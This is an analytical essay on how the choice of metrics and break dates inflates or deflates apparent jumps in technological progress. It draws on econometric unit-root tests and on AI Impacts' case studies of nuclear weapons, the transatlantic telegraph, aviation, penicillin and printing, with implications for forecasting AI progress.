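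Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, replied that a single break in an otherwise steady trend can make the standard test wrongly indicate a unit root. He devised a test that allowed for one break. For Nelson and Plosser's series, he modelled the break as a sudden change of level at the crash of 1929, and for post-war output, as a change of slope at the oil shock of 1973. With these breaks included, he rejected a unit root for 11 of the 14 long series and for post-war output. As he acknowledged, this result depends on treating the two events as coming from outside, rather than as part of the same random process that produced the ups and downs of other years.

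His critics objected that he knew which dates to pick. Banerjee, Lumsdaine and Stock (1992), in *Recursive and Sequential Tests of the Unit-Root and Trend-Break Hypotheses*, observe that a break at the oil shock is an appealing hypothesis because we already know that slower growth followed it. Similarly, a historian who measures the telegraph by the speed of short messages chooses that metric already knowing that the telegraph greatly improved it.

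Christiano (1988), in *Searching for a Break in GNP*, had already estimated how much this kind of knowledge could matter, in response to an earlier version of Perron's argument. He took two statistical models of post-war American output, neither of which contained a break, and generated 1,000 artificial histories from each. In every history he tested 154 possible dates and kept the one with the strongest evidence for a break. The standard test, which should have had a false alarm rate of 5%, found a break in 98% of the histories from one model and, after rounding, 100% of those from the other. Some of these false alarms arose because the standard test works badly on series this short. After Christiano corrected for that, choosing the date still produced false alarm rates of 72% and 65%. By the formula for independent tests, 20 to 25 independent tests would produce about the same rates as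 his 154 overlapping dates. Even when he searched only the six years from 1973 to 1978, the rate was between 17% and 20%.

In the real data, the evidence for a break was strongest at the start of 1950. If 1950 had been the only date considered, the p-value would have been about 0.005. After accounting for the choice of 1950 from 154 dates, the p-value was over 0.4, even under the model more favourable to a break.

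Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, applied the same reasoning to Perron's test. They ran it with the break at each possible date, kept the date that gave the strongest evidence against a unit root, and calculated new critical values (the thresholds a result must pass) to account for this search. Byrne and Perman's survey compares the results for 13 of Nelson and Plosser's series, presumably leaving out unemployment, for which Nelson and Plosser had already rejected a unit root. Perron rejected a unit root for ten of the 13. Zivot and Andrews rejected it for six using critical values meant for very long series, and for only three using values simulated for series of the actual length.

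Most of Perron's rejections did not hold up, but for industrial production and for both real and nominal output, Zivot and Andrews found even stronger evidence against a unit root than Perron had. They did not show that the other series have unit roots, since a test can fail to reject a false hypothesis. Banerjee and colleagues let the data choose the break date for seven rich countries and found that only Japan's output still looked like a steady trend with one break.

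Even the corrected thresholds depend on what one assumes an uneventful history looks like. Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, object that Zivot and Andrews allow for a break only if the series has no unit root. A series could have both, and the corrected test may then mistake the break for evidence against the unit root. The p in the formula for jumps has a similar weakness, because a researcher must decide what a smooth world would be like before estimating how often a metric would jump in one.

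Economists looking for a break could list every possible date, write down a rule for choosing among them and run the rule on thousands of artificial histories. Christiano warns that this is harder than it sounds, because researchers really choose dates by looking at graphs and talking to colleagues. Someone may sincerely report testing only 1973, on the advice of a colleague who had looked at the whole decade, and the right p-value then depends on what the colleague did. The 1973 break has a p-value of 0.045 on the standard test if 1973 is the only candidate. Christiano puts the p-value at 0.4 to 0.6 if 1973 is the best date from 1973 to 1978, and at 0.6 to 0.75 if it is the best from the whole of the 1970s. A historian of technology inherits the choice of metric in the same way, but has no complete list of possible metrics with which to simulate that choice.

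### If a jump in any important metric would matter

The most serious reply comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress. He argued that whether at least one metric shows a jump may be exactly what we want to know. He was responding to someone who doubted that GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, was a jump, because it followed the existing trend in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kokotajlo answered that no single measure matters, and that a jump in any strategically significant ability would count. GPT-3 might have followed the trend in perplexity and still have been a jump in reasoning or in writing code. He didn't think it was such a jump, but he thought other people were making jumps sound harder to achieve than they are.

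This is right as a point about risk. If eight abilities matter and each has an independent 10% chance of a jump, the chance that at least one jumps is 57%. Anyone who watches only perplexity and prepares for a 10% chance will be badly underprepared. The arithmetic that exaggerates the evidence from a careless search also correctly answers Kokotajlo's question, if two conditions hold.

One assumption is that metrics are listed because they are important, not because they jumped. AI Impacts reports ten events that produced a robust jump of more than a century in "at least one interesting metric". But a metric can become interesting because something jumped on it, in which case the list grows with each jump found. The group's stated concern is with "socially important metrics", which is nearer to what Kokotajlo has in mind. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*,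 AI Impacts judges that jumps of more than about ten years seem rare on "natural and desirable metrics". These could be three quite different lists, with different rates of jumps. A fair test for including a metric is whether someone who had never heard of the breakthrough would have listed it. A merchant in 1850 would certainly have listed the time it takes to send a price across the Atlantic, but nobody would have specified a 140-character message.

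The other condition is that the base rate comes from the same kind of list. Suppose historians search 20 independent metrics for each past technology and find that 88% of technologies jumped on at least one. A forecaster who cares about three metrics for a new technology, but uses that 88%, will put the chance of a jump at more than three times the correct 27%. A forecaster who cares about eight metrics, but uses a 10% rate from studies of one metric each, will expect far too few jumps. The lists should also match in how closely their metrics move together. If language models tend to get better at reasoning, coding and writing at the same time, eight abilities provide far fewer than eight independent chances of a jump, and the 57% for eight independent metrics is too high. To get a usable base rate, somebody would have to draw up a comparable list of important metrics for each past technology,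 without regard to what jumped, and then count how many technologies jumped on at least one.

Meeting both conditions makes the forecast sound, but a jump would still be weak evidence for the jumpy world. If 20 independent metrics are important, a jump on at least one of them is 88% likely even in the smooth world, so it makes sense to prepare for one. But such a jump would favour the jumpy world by only 1.14 to 1, and would give almost no reason to expect the other metrics to jump too.

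## Do famous jumps survive a change of metric?

An invention that jumped on one important metric out of eight is weaker evidence that technology progresses in jumps than one that jumped on seven. Nobody has counted these jumps for most famous inventions, but AI Impacts has measured several on more than one metric, and other records allow a few more comparisons. Nuclear weapons are a good place to start because people often cite them as proof that technology can jump.

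### Nuclear weapons per kilogram

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures explosives by their relative effectiveness factor, the kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of the explosive. This factor rose from around 0.5 to 2 over about a thousand years. Fat Man, the 1945 Nagasaki bomb, reached about 4,500. If the earlier growth was exponential, Fat Man was about 7,000 years ahead of the trend.

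The old trend was so slow, with the factor quadrupling in a thousand years, that a chemist who suddenly made explosives twice as powerful would have been about 500 years ahead. A 15% improvement would have been enough for a hundred-year jump. This slow trend inflates the number of years in Fat Man's jump, but Fat Man would have been a large jump even against a much faster trend. It multiplied the factor by more than 2,000, which would have put it about a century ahead even if explosives had been improving by 8% a year.

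The number of years also depends on the trend's shape. AI Impacts still finds more than 3,000 years if it assumes a straight line, or if it keeps the exponential and ignores early gunpowder. With the rounded figures above, a straight line gives about three million years, because a factor that gains 1.5 in a thousand years would need that long to gain another 4,500. The exact number therefore means little, but the jump is large under any plausible trend.

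Even a per-kilogram metric depends on what is weighed. AI Impacts divides by the weight of the whole bomb for Fat Man but only by the weight of the explosive for TNT, which slightly understates the jump. The British MAUD Committee (1941), a group of scientists who studied whether a uranium bomb was possible, planned a weapon with 25 pounds of active material and the force of 1,800 tons of TNT. Per pound of uranium, that is about 160,000 times the power of TNT. But the gun needed to fire the two pieces of uranium together could weigh up to a ton, and including it lowers the figure to about 1,800.

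A tougher test is to count damage instead of energy. The War Department's *The Effects of the Atomic Bomb on National Security* (1947) puts the bomb's energy at 20,000 tons of TNT in a single charge, but estimates that 800 to 900 tons would do the same blast damage if split into small charges and spread efficiently. On that basis, Fat Man's factor drops from 4,500 to about 190. At one doubling every 500 years, this is still a jump of more than 3,000 years.

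Physics explains why the jump survives all these changes. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) reports that nuclear materials typically hold about a hundred thousand times as much energy as chemical ones of the same weight, with a wide gap between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear source. Grace also argued that a feeble first bomb was impossible, because a chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material. A commenter objected that impure plutonium can produce a small "fizzle", and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with a yield of only ten tons of TNT. Another replied that such a weapon still looks much more like other nuclear weapons when its yield is divided by its weight.

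That exchange separates power per bomb from power per kilogram. If engineers had started with tiny nuclear weapons, power per bomb might have risen smoothly while power per kilogram jumped. Even with the bombs they did build, the power of the largest explosion grew much less than the relative effectiveness factor. In 1917 a ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of explosives blew up at Halifax, Canada, and Fat Man was only about eight times as powerful as that explosion. The MAUD Committee's planned bomb would have been less powerful than the Halifax explosion.

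### Nuclear weapons per dollar

Someone who wants to blow things up cheaply would care more about explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates the following costs in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, about 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, about 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, average including development | $111,000 |

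On these figures, the bomb did not make explosive energy cheaper. Even excluding development costs, an additional bomb cost 60% more than the same amount of energy from TNT and three times as much as from ammonium nitrate.

The figures are shaky, though, because the cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote. Just before Fat Man's plane took off, an admiral asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, what the bomb had cost, and Sweeney said about $25 million. AI Impacts converts this to $335 million in 2014 dollars and divides by 20,000 tons.

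The average cost per ton of TNT equivalent assumes a development cost of $20 billion, spread over the nine bombs that the United States had apparently built by the end of its 1946 Bikini tests. Another estimate of the development cost, $26 billion, would raise the average to $144,000. The average also falls with each additional bomb, so it depends on when the researcher stops counting. For a 2013 American plan to build or refurbish 3,000 weapons, AI Impacts very roughly estimates $400 per ton, far below the price of TNT.

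The conventional prices are no more reliable. AI Impacts dates its TNT price to 1920 but takes it from a congressional hearing on a 1918 budget bill. American prices rose by about a third between those years, so if the price is from 1918, TNT cost nearly $14,000 a ton in 2014 dollars. Both dates are about 25 years before Fat Man. The price also covers only the explosive, not a casing or fuse, while Sweeney was talking about a complete weapon. AI Impacts acknowledges that it may have badly underestimated the cost of conventional bombs.

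Without a series of earlier prices, nobody can calculate a jump per dollar. AI Impacts concludes only that a surprising gain in cost-effectiveness seems unlikely. To see how wrong the prices would have to be for a hundred-year jump, suppose that explosive power per dollar had been improving by 1% a year. The jump would require a 2.7-fold improvement. At $16,800 per ton of explosive power, one more atomic bomb would have met that threshold only if complete conventional bombs cost about $45,000 per ton, more than four times the price of the TNT inside them. That seems high, but these sources aren't enough to rule it out.

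### Which measures mattered?

A historian of explosives could measure progress per kilogram or per dollar. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, Grace (2015) argues that some metrics matter more than others, and that progress may be smoother on the ones people care about most.

Grace considers two reasons for this. The first is that people start a project as soon as it becomes a reasonable deal, before it can become a spectacular one. She rejects this explanation for the bomb, although its great power and very high cost seem to fit, because most physicists thought a bomb impossible until a few years before 1945, so nobody had been waiting for it to become affordable. The second is that people look hard for improvements in whatever they value, so where many small improvements exist, they find them one at a time and the metric rises steadily. She thinks people cared more about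 the cost of an explosion than about its weight, so the smoother record on cost gives this explanation some support.

Energy per dollar is itself only a stand-in for what a government at war wants. Grace suggests that destruction per dollar would be closer, the effect on the chance of winning closer still, and the effect on the national interest closest of all. She guesses that progress is generally smoother on the closer measures. If so, a jump in power per kilogram would be a poor guide to how suddenly the things people value can change.

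But Grace notes that the atomic bomb may be an exception to her rule. One aircraft could deliver it, while delivering the same energy in ordinary bombs took a fleet, and the planes and crews seem to have cost much more than the bombs. The total cost of an explosion, including delivery, may therefore have dropped suddenly even if the cost of the explosive did not.

Suppose a bomber carried five tons of TNT. An air force would need 4,000 flights to deliver 20,000 tons, and the TNT would cost $210 million at AI Impacts' price. A $335 million atomic bomb would be cheaper if each extra flight cost more than about $31,000 in 2014 dollars, which is easy to believe. But matching the atomic bomb's blast damage would take only about 850 tons of TNT, by the War Department's estimate. That means 170 flights and $9 million of TNT, so the atomic bomb would be cheaper only if each extra flight cost more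 than $1.9 million. In this example, energy per aircraft jumped by a factor of 4,000 and blast damage per aircraft by a factor of 170, but whether the operation became cheaper depends on which of the two the air force wanted.

American military leaders disagreed about the bomb's cost too. Time's *World War III Preview* reports that General Arnold, who led the US Army Air Forces during the war, believed B-29s with atomic bombs could have done everything they did to Japan in one day, for $200 million in bombs. At Sweeney's price, $200 million would have bought only eight bombs, so Arnold presumably had a much cheaper bomb in mind. He complained that destruction from the air had become "too cheap and easy". A year later, the War Department described the bomb as relatively expensive for a single weapon.

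Interest in the atomic bomb's power per weight predates the bomb itself. In 1941 the MAUD Committee expressed the planned bomb's power in tons of TNT and checked that a modern bomber could lift it. But to justify building the bomb, it stressed the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and "the saving in air effort". It also expected the bomb to be considerably cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy and damage. The committee thought a £5 million plant could make three bombs a month, so spreading the cost of the plant over a single year's output would have added only about £77 per ton of TNT equivalent. On AI Impacts' figures, the forecast of lower costs was wrong for the first bombs.

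A list of metrics drawn from the MAUD report would therefore have included the saving in aircraft, on which the bomb jumped, and the cost of the energy, on which it probably didn't. The committee already knew of uranium's potential, so the list isn't entirely independent of the breakthrough. But weight limits what any plane can carry, so even an air force that had never heard of nuclear fission would have had good reason to track explosive power per kilogram.

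### The telegraph and the length of a message

For the 1858 transatlantic telegraph, message length is the metric that matters most. AI Impacts' jump of 2,085 years is for a 140-character message. Grace estimated that a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words, based on the pace of one message, Queen Victoria's greeting to the American president. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) describes two other messages that travelled at very different speeds that August. The last column below shows the length above which a nine-day voyage would have been faster, at each message's pace.

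| Message | Words | Hours | Words per hour | Longest message that beats the ship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official message | 14 | 17 | 0.8 | about 180 words |
| Queen Victoria's greeting | 98 | 16 | 6 | about 1,300 words |
| President Buchanan's reply | 149 | 10 | 15 | about 3,200 words |

The cable was therefore faster than a ship for messages up to a certain length, which was somewhere between 180 and 3,200 words. All three of these messages arrived far sooner than a ship could have brought them.

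AI Impacts says that it chose 140 characters "somewhat arbitrarily". It also expected the restriction to the Atlantic to make a jump more likely, because the restriction excludes inventions such as the semaphore telegraph, a chain of signalling towers that worked only on land. AI Impacts' own figures for ship speeds allow a rough check of how much the message length mattered. Columbus averaged 5.8 knots on his second voyage in 1493, and the fastest steamships reached about 14 knots before the cable, so speeds grew by 0.24% a year. The Queen's 98-word message crossed more than thirteen times as fast as a ship would have carried it, which put it about 1,000 years ahead of that trend. At the same pace, even a message of 1,000 words would have been a century ahead. Choosing 140 characters makes the jump larger, but a researcher could have chosen almost any ordinary message and still found a jump.

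A researcher could also have required the service to last. The 1858 cable failed within weeks, and messages went by ship again for the next eight years. Counting only lasting services would move the jump to the 1866 cable. The jump would presumably be even larger than 2,085 years, because the new cable was faster than the old one and would be compared only with ships. AI Impacts counts every record, so it credits 1858 with the leap over ships and 1866 with a further 1,335 years.

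The jump disappears when the metric includes capacity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a link carries per second by the distance it covers, and finds no jump of more than ten years on this metric between 1840 and 2015. According to a note on the page, it contains uncorrected errors, but AI Impacts thinks they probably don't affect this conclusion.

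### The 1919 flight and its threshold

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew from Newfoundland to Ireland in a modified bomber, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic. They averaged 106 knots, about four times the record for ships. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* measures this as a jump of 351 years.

Aeroplanes had become faster gradually. Grace points out that the Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. Planes improved in both speed and range over the next sixteen years, but the gains in speed didn't count towards the Atlantic record until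 planes could fly far enough to cross, so they all entered the record at once.

The 1919 jump disappears if we measure speed through the air instead. AI Impacts finds only one jump of more than ten years in airspeed records between 1903 and 1976. That was a 19-year jump in 1956, when the British jet Fairey Delta 2 set the record.

Both metrics are natural, but they suit different purposes. An engineer who wanted to know how fast aircraft were improving would choose airspeed. A traveler who needed to reach London quickly would have had no use for a fast plane that lacked the range to get there, so the traveler's metric should include the range threshold. A forecaster could have used both, by tracking speed and range separately and estimating when a plane would be able to make the crossing.

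The definition of a passenger crossing is less clear. For 1841 to 1909, AI Impacts takes its records from the Blue Riband, an unofficial honour for the fastest passenger liner in regular service. Alcock and Brown were competing for a newspaper's cash prize and carried no paying passengers. AI Impacts includes their flight because it accepts any system that very probably could have carried a live person across. If it had required regular service throughout, the first aeroplane would have entered the record later, when planes were faster, and the jump would probably have been larger.

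AI Impacts also lists the same flight as a 351-year jump in the speed of sending a military payload across the Atlantic. This adds little reassurance, because a plane that can carry two men can also carry some bombs. Finding a jump on a second metric is reassuring only if the jump could have been absent from that metric.

The shipping records give some support to Grace's argument about valued metrics. AI Impacts finds only one jump in the period when shipowners competed for the Blue Riband, a ten-year jump by the steamship *Oregon* in 1884. In the later period, when pilots seem to have paid less attention to Atlantic records, it finds four jumps of 19 to 25 years. The evidence is weak because the technology and the quality of the records also changed.

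### Penicillin

A famous invention can fail to produce a jump on several metrics, as penicillin did. AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) explains how close penicillin came to a jump on each of four metrics.

Reported cases in the United States fell by about 80% in fifteen years, but the largest change, in 1944, equaled only four years of progress at the earlier rate. The figures start in 1941, so there is hardly any earlier trend for comparison. For deaths, the largest departure from trend equaled five years of progress and came around 1940, two years before the country had produced enough penicillin to treat ten patients.

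The cure rate did not jump either. The earlier treatment, arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of those who completed it, while an early result for penicillin was 85%, though AI Impacts did not check whether the two figures define success the same way. But a full course of arsenic and bismuth took about a year and could be toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received one, while nearly all could complete a course of penicillin. If we count everyone who began treatment, the cure rate rises from about 23% to about 85%.

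AI Impacts tried to capture this with its last measure, the overall burden of treatment. It found enormous progress but doubted there was a large jump, because the arsenic drugs had already been a huge advance on mercury only a few decades before. It had no numbers for this measure and checked both the burden and the cure rate only briefly.

The length of syphilis treatment might give a different answer. Mercury treatment typically went on for years, arsenic and bismuth took about one year, and early penicillin took about eight days. The last step, a 45-fold reduction, looks much larger than the one before it. A patient would certainly have cared about this, but anyone who proposes the metric now already knows about the eight days. Penicillin also treats other diseases. The first patient to receive American-made penicillin had a streptococcal infection of the blood, and a historian who began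 with such infections might find a jump that can't be seen in the syphilis figures.

### The printing press

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in book production* assesses Gutenberg's printing press using the number of books produced in western Europe and the real price of books in England. Ideally it would have used something such as pages produced per worker per hour, but there was no data for that, and the records for the other two metrics go back further.

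Output in 1500, after the printing press arrived, was about 180 years ahead of its trend. But the same series also jumps 161 years in 900 and 134 years in 1200, long before Gutenberg. Each early point covers a century, so an ordinary fluctuation can easily look like a hundred-year jump. The change in growth rate was clearer, with the doubling time falling from 104 years to 43.

Whether printing caused a jump in book prices depends on where the trend begins. English book prices appear to have fallen sharply twice, once around 1350, perhaps because paper replaced parchment, and again after printing. If the trend starts after the arrival of paper, printing caused a jump under a wide range of assumptions. If it includes the age of parchment, printing could have continued an existing fall in prices. Only 32 price quotations survive from before 1450, too few to settle which starting point is right.

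One order gives some idea of what the missing metric might have shown. In 1483 a press in Florence charged three florins per section to print 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato. A scribe might have charged one florin per section for a single copy, so printing cut the cost per copy by a factor of about 341. Even after allowing for the 44 years since Gutenberg began, this would be less than a hundred-year jump only if scribes had been getting about 4% cheaper every year. That is hard to believe, so printing probably did produce a jump in the cost of copying, unless the saving came in several steps that the records miss.

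This metric also depends on a hidden choice, the number of copies. If the three florins mainly paid for setting the type, a customer who wanted only one copy would have paid less by hiring the scribe. The price to readers also fell by less than 341-fold. In the Netherlands, real book prices fell about fivefold between 1460 and 1550.

### Breech-loading rifles

A breech-loading rifle is loaded at the rear of the barrel, which is quicker than pushing a bullet down from the muzzle. Someone suggested it to AI Impacts as a possible jump in military strength, because it fired fast and soldiers could use it lying down. AI Impacts' *Effects of breech loading rifles on historic trends in firearm progress* (2020) checked only the rate of fire and found no sign of a jump. Two early breech-loaders, the British Ferguson of 1777 and the Prussian needle gun of 1841, fired about six rounds a minute. Well-trained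 soldiers could already fire four with a musket, and some revolvers were at least as fast as the breech-loaders.

AI Impacts left open whether there was a jump in some combination of qualities or in a narrower metric. An obvious narrower metric is the rate of fire from a lying position. If muskets are very awkward to load while lying down, a breech-loader could be a large improvement on this metric even though its ordinary rate of fire was unremarkable. A soldier under fire might think this rate more important than the standing rate, even though the metric sounds contrived.

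In *Discovering a Regularity*, Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019) rate 800 years of small arms, from longbows to assault rifles, by multiplying bullet speed, effective range, bullet mass and rate of fire, each raised to a power. In their preferred version, going from four rounds a minute to six in 1841, with everything else unchanged, would equal only about six and a half years of progress.

This can't settle the question, because Kott and colleagues chose the powers to make the combined measure follow a regular trend. The power for rate of fire is 0.02 if they assume a simple exponential and 0.92 if they assume one of the accelerating curves. A version with a sudden change of growth rate in 1832 fits the data slightly better than the smooth curve they prefer, though its forecasts had larger errors in their tests. A change of growth rate is not a jump, but this fit shows that the smoothness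 was partly their choice.

### Natural metrics and contrived ones

A metric passes the previous test for inclusion if someone who had never heard of the breakthrough would have listed it. The table shows the result of that test for the metric most favourable to each invention.

| Invention | Most favourable metric | Where no jump appeared | Would someone have listed the favourable metric beforehand? |
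|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Power per kilogram | Power per dollar, on weak evidence | Yes, because weight limits what a plane can carry |
| Telegraph of 1858 | Time to deliver a short message | Long messages; capacity times distance | Yes, though not at exactly 140 characters |
| Flight of 1919 | Speed across the Atlantic | Airspeed | Yes, because shipowners already competed on it |
| Printing press | Cost of copying, not measured as a trend | Price, if the trend includes parchment | Yes, because copying was the main cost of a book |
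| Penicillin | Length of treatment, not measured as a trend | Syphilis cases and deaths; probably cure rate and overall burden | Probably, as one of several |
| Breech-loading rifle | Rate of fire lying down, not measured | Ordinary rate of fire | Doubtful |

All three measured jumps depend on the metric to some extent, but none requires a contrived one. The nuclear weapons jump is the most robust. Measured per kilogram, it survives every reasonable change to the trend, the weight or the measure of damage, and disappears only when cost replaces weight. The telegraph's jump holds for most messages that people would have paid to send. The 1919 jump is the most fragile, because it comes entirely from requiring the plane to cross the whole ocean, though travellers had good reason to require that.

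AI Impacts found no clear jump for the printing press or penicillin, but these findings are less settled than they appear. In both cases, it had no usable data series for the metric on which a jump seems most likely. Historians can measure only what earlier people recorded, so they may miss a jump simply because the relevant records don't exist.

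## How far did the choice of metrics shape surveys of past jumps?

Most of these cases come from a single survey, in which AI Impacts looked for technological jumps and counted those it found. A forecaster may want to use that count as a base rate for jumps. Whether it is a fair one depends on how the researchers selected their technologies and metrics.

### How AI Impacts chose its trends

Between 2015 and 2019, AI Impacts collected around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. It asked on Facebook and Quora, and offered a bounty on its website for suggestions that proved to be jumps. The researchers also searched Google Images for abrupt graphs and noted what the graphs were about. A trend found that way already has a metric that shows the jump.

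For other suggestions, the researchers looked for data on related quantities. They explain that if someone told them fishing hooks became radically stronger in 1997, they might look up the strength of hooks over the years, but also what hooks cost or how many fish a single hook could catch. They favoured metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and those with clear, easily collected data. They left out many suggestions because they found no relevant data, and they never started or finished investigating about fifty.

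As safeguards, they also excluded contrived metrics, near-duplicates, and metrics that hardly anyone cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square. These rules keep out the worst candidates, but they don't exclude a natural metric that comes to mind because an invention was famous for it.

The researchers also didn't keep a full count of the metrics they tried. They say they often began investigating a metric and then set it aside or gave up. AI Impacts links to a list of the suggestions it didn't use, which shows the technologies it passed over but not every metric. If the researchers gave up sooner on trends that looked smooth, the trends they finished would contain too many jumps. There is no evidence that they did, but there is also no way to check.

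As a last safeguard, Grace herself judged whether each jump was robust, which cut the number of large jumps from 39 to 14. She expects that more work could add or remove one or two of the events behind those 14, but would be surprised if it added or removed more than three. Her test guards against noisy data but not against choosing the metric after the breakthrough, because a metric that somebody picked for its clean, dramatic jump will pass easily.

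### How loose is the upper bound?

The researchers ended up with 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 of them, or 32% of all 38, had a large robust one. The 88 jumps came from 63 events, since some events caused jumps in several metrics. Ten events produced all the large robust jumps.

AI Impacts calls its results, including the 32%, "a loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump, because it selected trends that it thought might contain large jumps. To see how loose the bound could be, suppose that each of the 38 metrics was the most dramatic of three independent ones that somebody could have suggested. The 32% would then be the chance of a large robust jump on at least one of three metrics, and a metric picked at random would have had one only 12% of the time. With eight metrics instead of three, the figure would be under 5%. Allowing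 for correlation between the metrics would raise these estimates towards 32%, while allowing for the selection of promising technologies would lower them further.

Two features of the results suggest that the choice of metric didn't fully determine them. The researchers were trying to find jumps, yet 18 of the 38 trends had none of even ten years. The survey also found about three events per area, so many of the jumps can't have been the reason for choosing the metric. For example, a researcher who chose a metric because of Whitney's cotton gin would not have chosen it because of two obscure earlier gins. Grace once thought jumps were rare, since good examples were hard to find, but she changed her mind partly because the group kept finding jumps where it wasn't looking for them. However, 48 of the 63 events produced no robust jump, so many of the unsought jumps probably come from sparse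 or erratic records, which weakens this evidence.

The 32% figure could also be too low. AI Impacts examined some trends only for short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. For seven trends it had too little data to say whether progress was linear or exponential, and it found no jumps in any of those. Among the 30 trends whose shape it could describe, two-thirds had a jump of some kind, compared with 53% of all 38. Calling 32% an upper bound therefore assumes that selecting trends likely to contain jumps raised the figure more than missed jumps lowered it. That is probably right, since the survey offered a reward for jumps, but the data don't establish it.

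### Product features

AI Impacts also sorted its metrics by how closely they match the purpose of the activity. A feature is a desirable quality that covers much less than the whole purpose, such as the size of a ship. A performance measure roughly captures the purpose, such as cotton ginned per person per day for a gin. A value measure also accounts for costs. Separately, the group distinguished products that people use from technical quantities, such as the energy of particles in an accelerator.

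| Kind of metric | Trends | Trends with a jump | Jumps | Jumps per trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 13 | 73 | 4.6 |
| Technical features | 8 | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| All other kinds | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0.6 |

The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 metrics averaged 0.7. This is the survey's most important result on the choice of metric, because a historian can usually choose to measure a product by one of its features or by its overall performance.

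Some of the gap comes from counting the same objects more than once. The four lists of tall structures contain 25 jumps, but only 13 structures made them. AI Impacts measured Royal Navy ships by both cargo capacity and weight, which produced 17 jumps, and the *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, added one more on each measure. If all of these count as product features, heights and ship sizes supply 44 of the 73 jumps. That would leave around 29 jumps across eight to ten other trends, or roughly three to four each. The Royal Navy's 17 jumps are especially sensitive to the choice of curve, because they all disappear if the trend is treated as a hyperbola.

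The 88 jumps came from 63 events, so 25 of them are repeats. Even if every repeat was on a product feature, those metrics would still have 48 jumps, or three per trend. Poor data may also have made the other metrics look too smooth. If all seven trends with too little data were among the 22 for those other metrics, leaving them out would raise the average from 0.7 jumps per trend to one. Together, these corrections would reduce the gap from nearly seven to one to three to one. Some of the remaining gap could come from the length of the records, since the heights go back to the pyramids while the image-recognition results cover only two years.

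There may also be a real difference, because a builder can push one feature very far by giving up others. In 1918 Germany shelled Paris from 75 miles away with a gun that sent shells about 25 miles high, 227 years ahead of the trend for altitude. The shells carried little explosive, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun couldn't reliably hit anything smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but according to Grace, it apparently never filled its holds and lost money for years. Neither would look as impressive on a metric that measured what people want from a gun or a ship.

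But a free choice of metric would produce the same pattern. A ship has dozens of features and only a few sensible measures of overall performance, so someone looking for a jump has many more features to try. Grace also suggests that outsiders may be better at recognising jumps in features, so that the features they suggest more often turn out to contain jumps, and that features may be easier to measure. The survey included only three measures of value, all hard to assess, and found no jumps on any. A random sample of features would help to separate these explanations, but AI Impacts didn't draw one.

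The ten events behind the large robust jumps are concentrated too. Four of them (the two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight and the first intercontinental missile) come from three metrics of speed across the Atlantic. Like the aeroplane, the missile could enter these records only once it had the range to cross the ocean. Grace calculates that a ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross even at the narrowest point. In 1957 even that minimum speed was hundreds of years ahead of the trend set by aircraft. If the metric had used a shorter distance, slower missiles could have entered the record earlier and the jump might have been smaller.

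### Three surveys with other rules

If the choice of metric matters this much, researchers who choose metrics by other rules should get different answers. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, judged a ready-made list of technologies without fixing any metric. Koh and Magee derived their metrics from what energy technology is for. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) used the main quality on which products in each market competed.

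| Survey | Source of the technologies | Choice of metric | Test for a jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Suggestions of likely jumps | Partly for the likelihood of a jump | At least ten years ahead of the trend | Jumps on 20 of 38 trends |
| Sempere | A Wikipedia list | None fixed | His own judgement | 12 big jumps in 50 technologies |
| Koh and Magee | Storing, moving and converting energy | Output, usually divided by volume, mass or cost | Graphs and fitted curves | No jumps, with one possible exception |
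| Sood and colleagues | Six markets, from lighting to car batteries | The main basis of competition | Any improvement, however small | Steps separated by waits |

The answers do differ, but so does nearly everything else about the surveys, including what they mean by a jump.

### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

Sempere wanted a list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. He took 50 technologies whose histories Wikipedia covers, from aviation to roller coasters, and read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia. He concluded that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He rated 12 of the jumps as big (24% of the technologies), although one of them, the transistor, was only a "maybe". He guessed that about a third of the 12 would meet the standard for a large robust jump. That would be 8% of the technologies, a quarter of the share that AI Impacts found among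 its trends.

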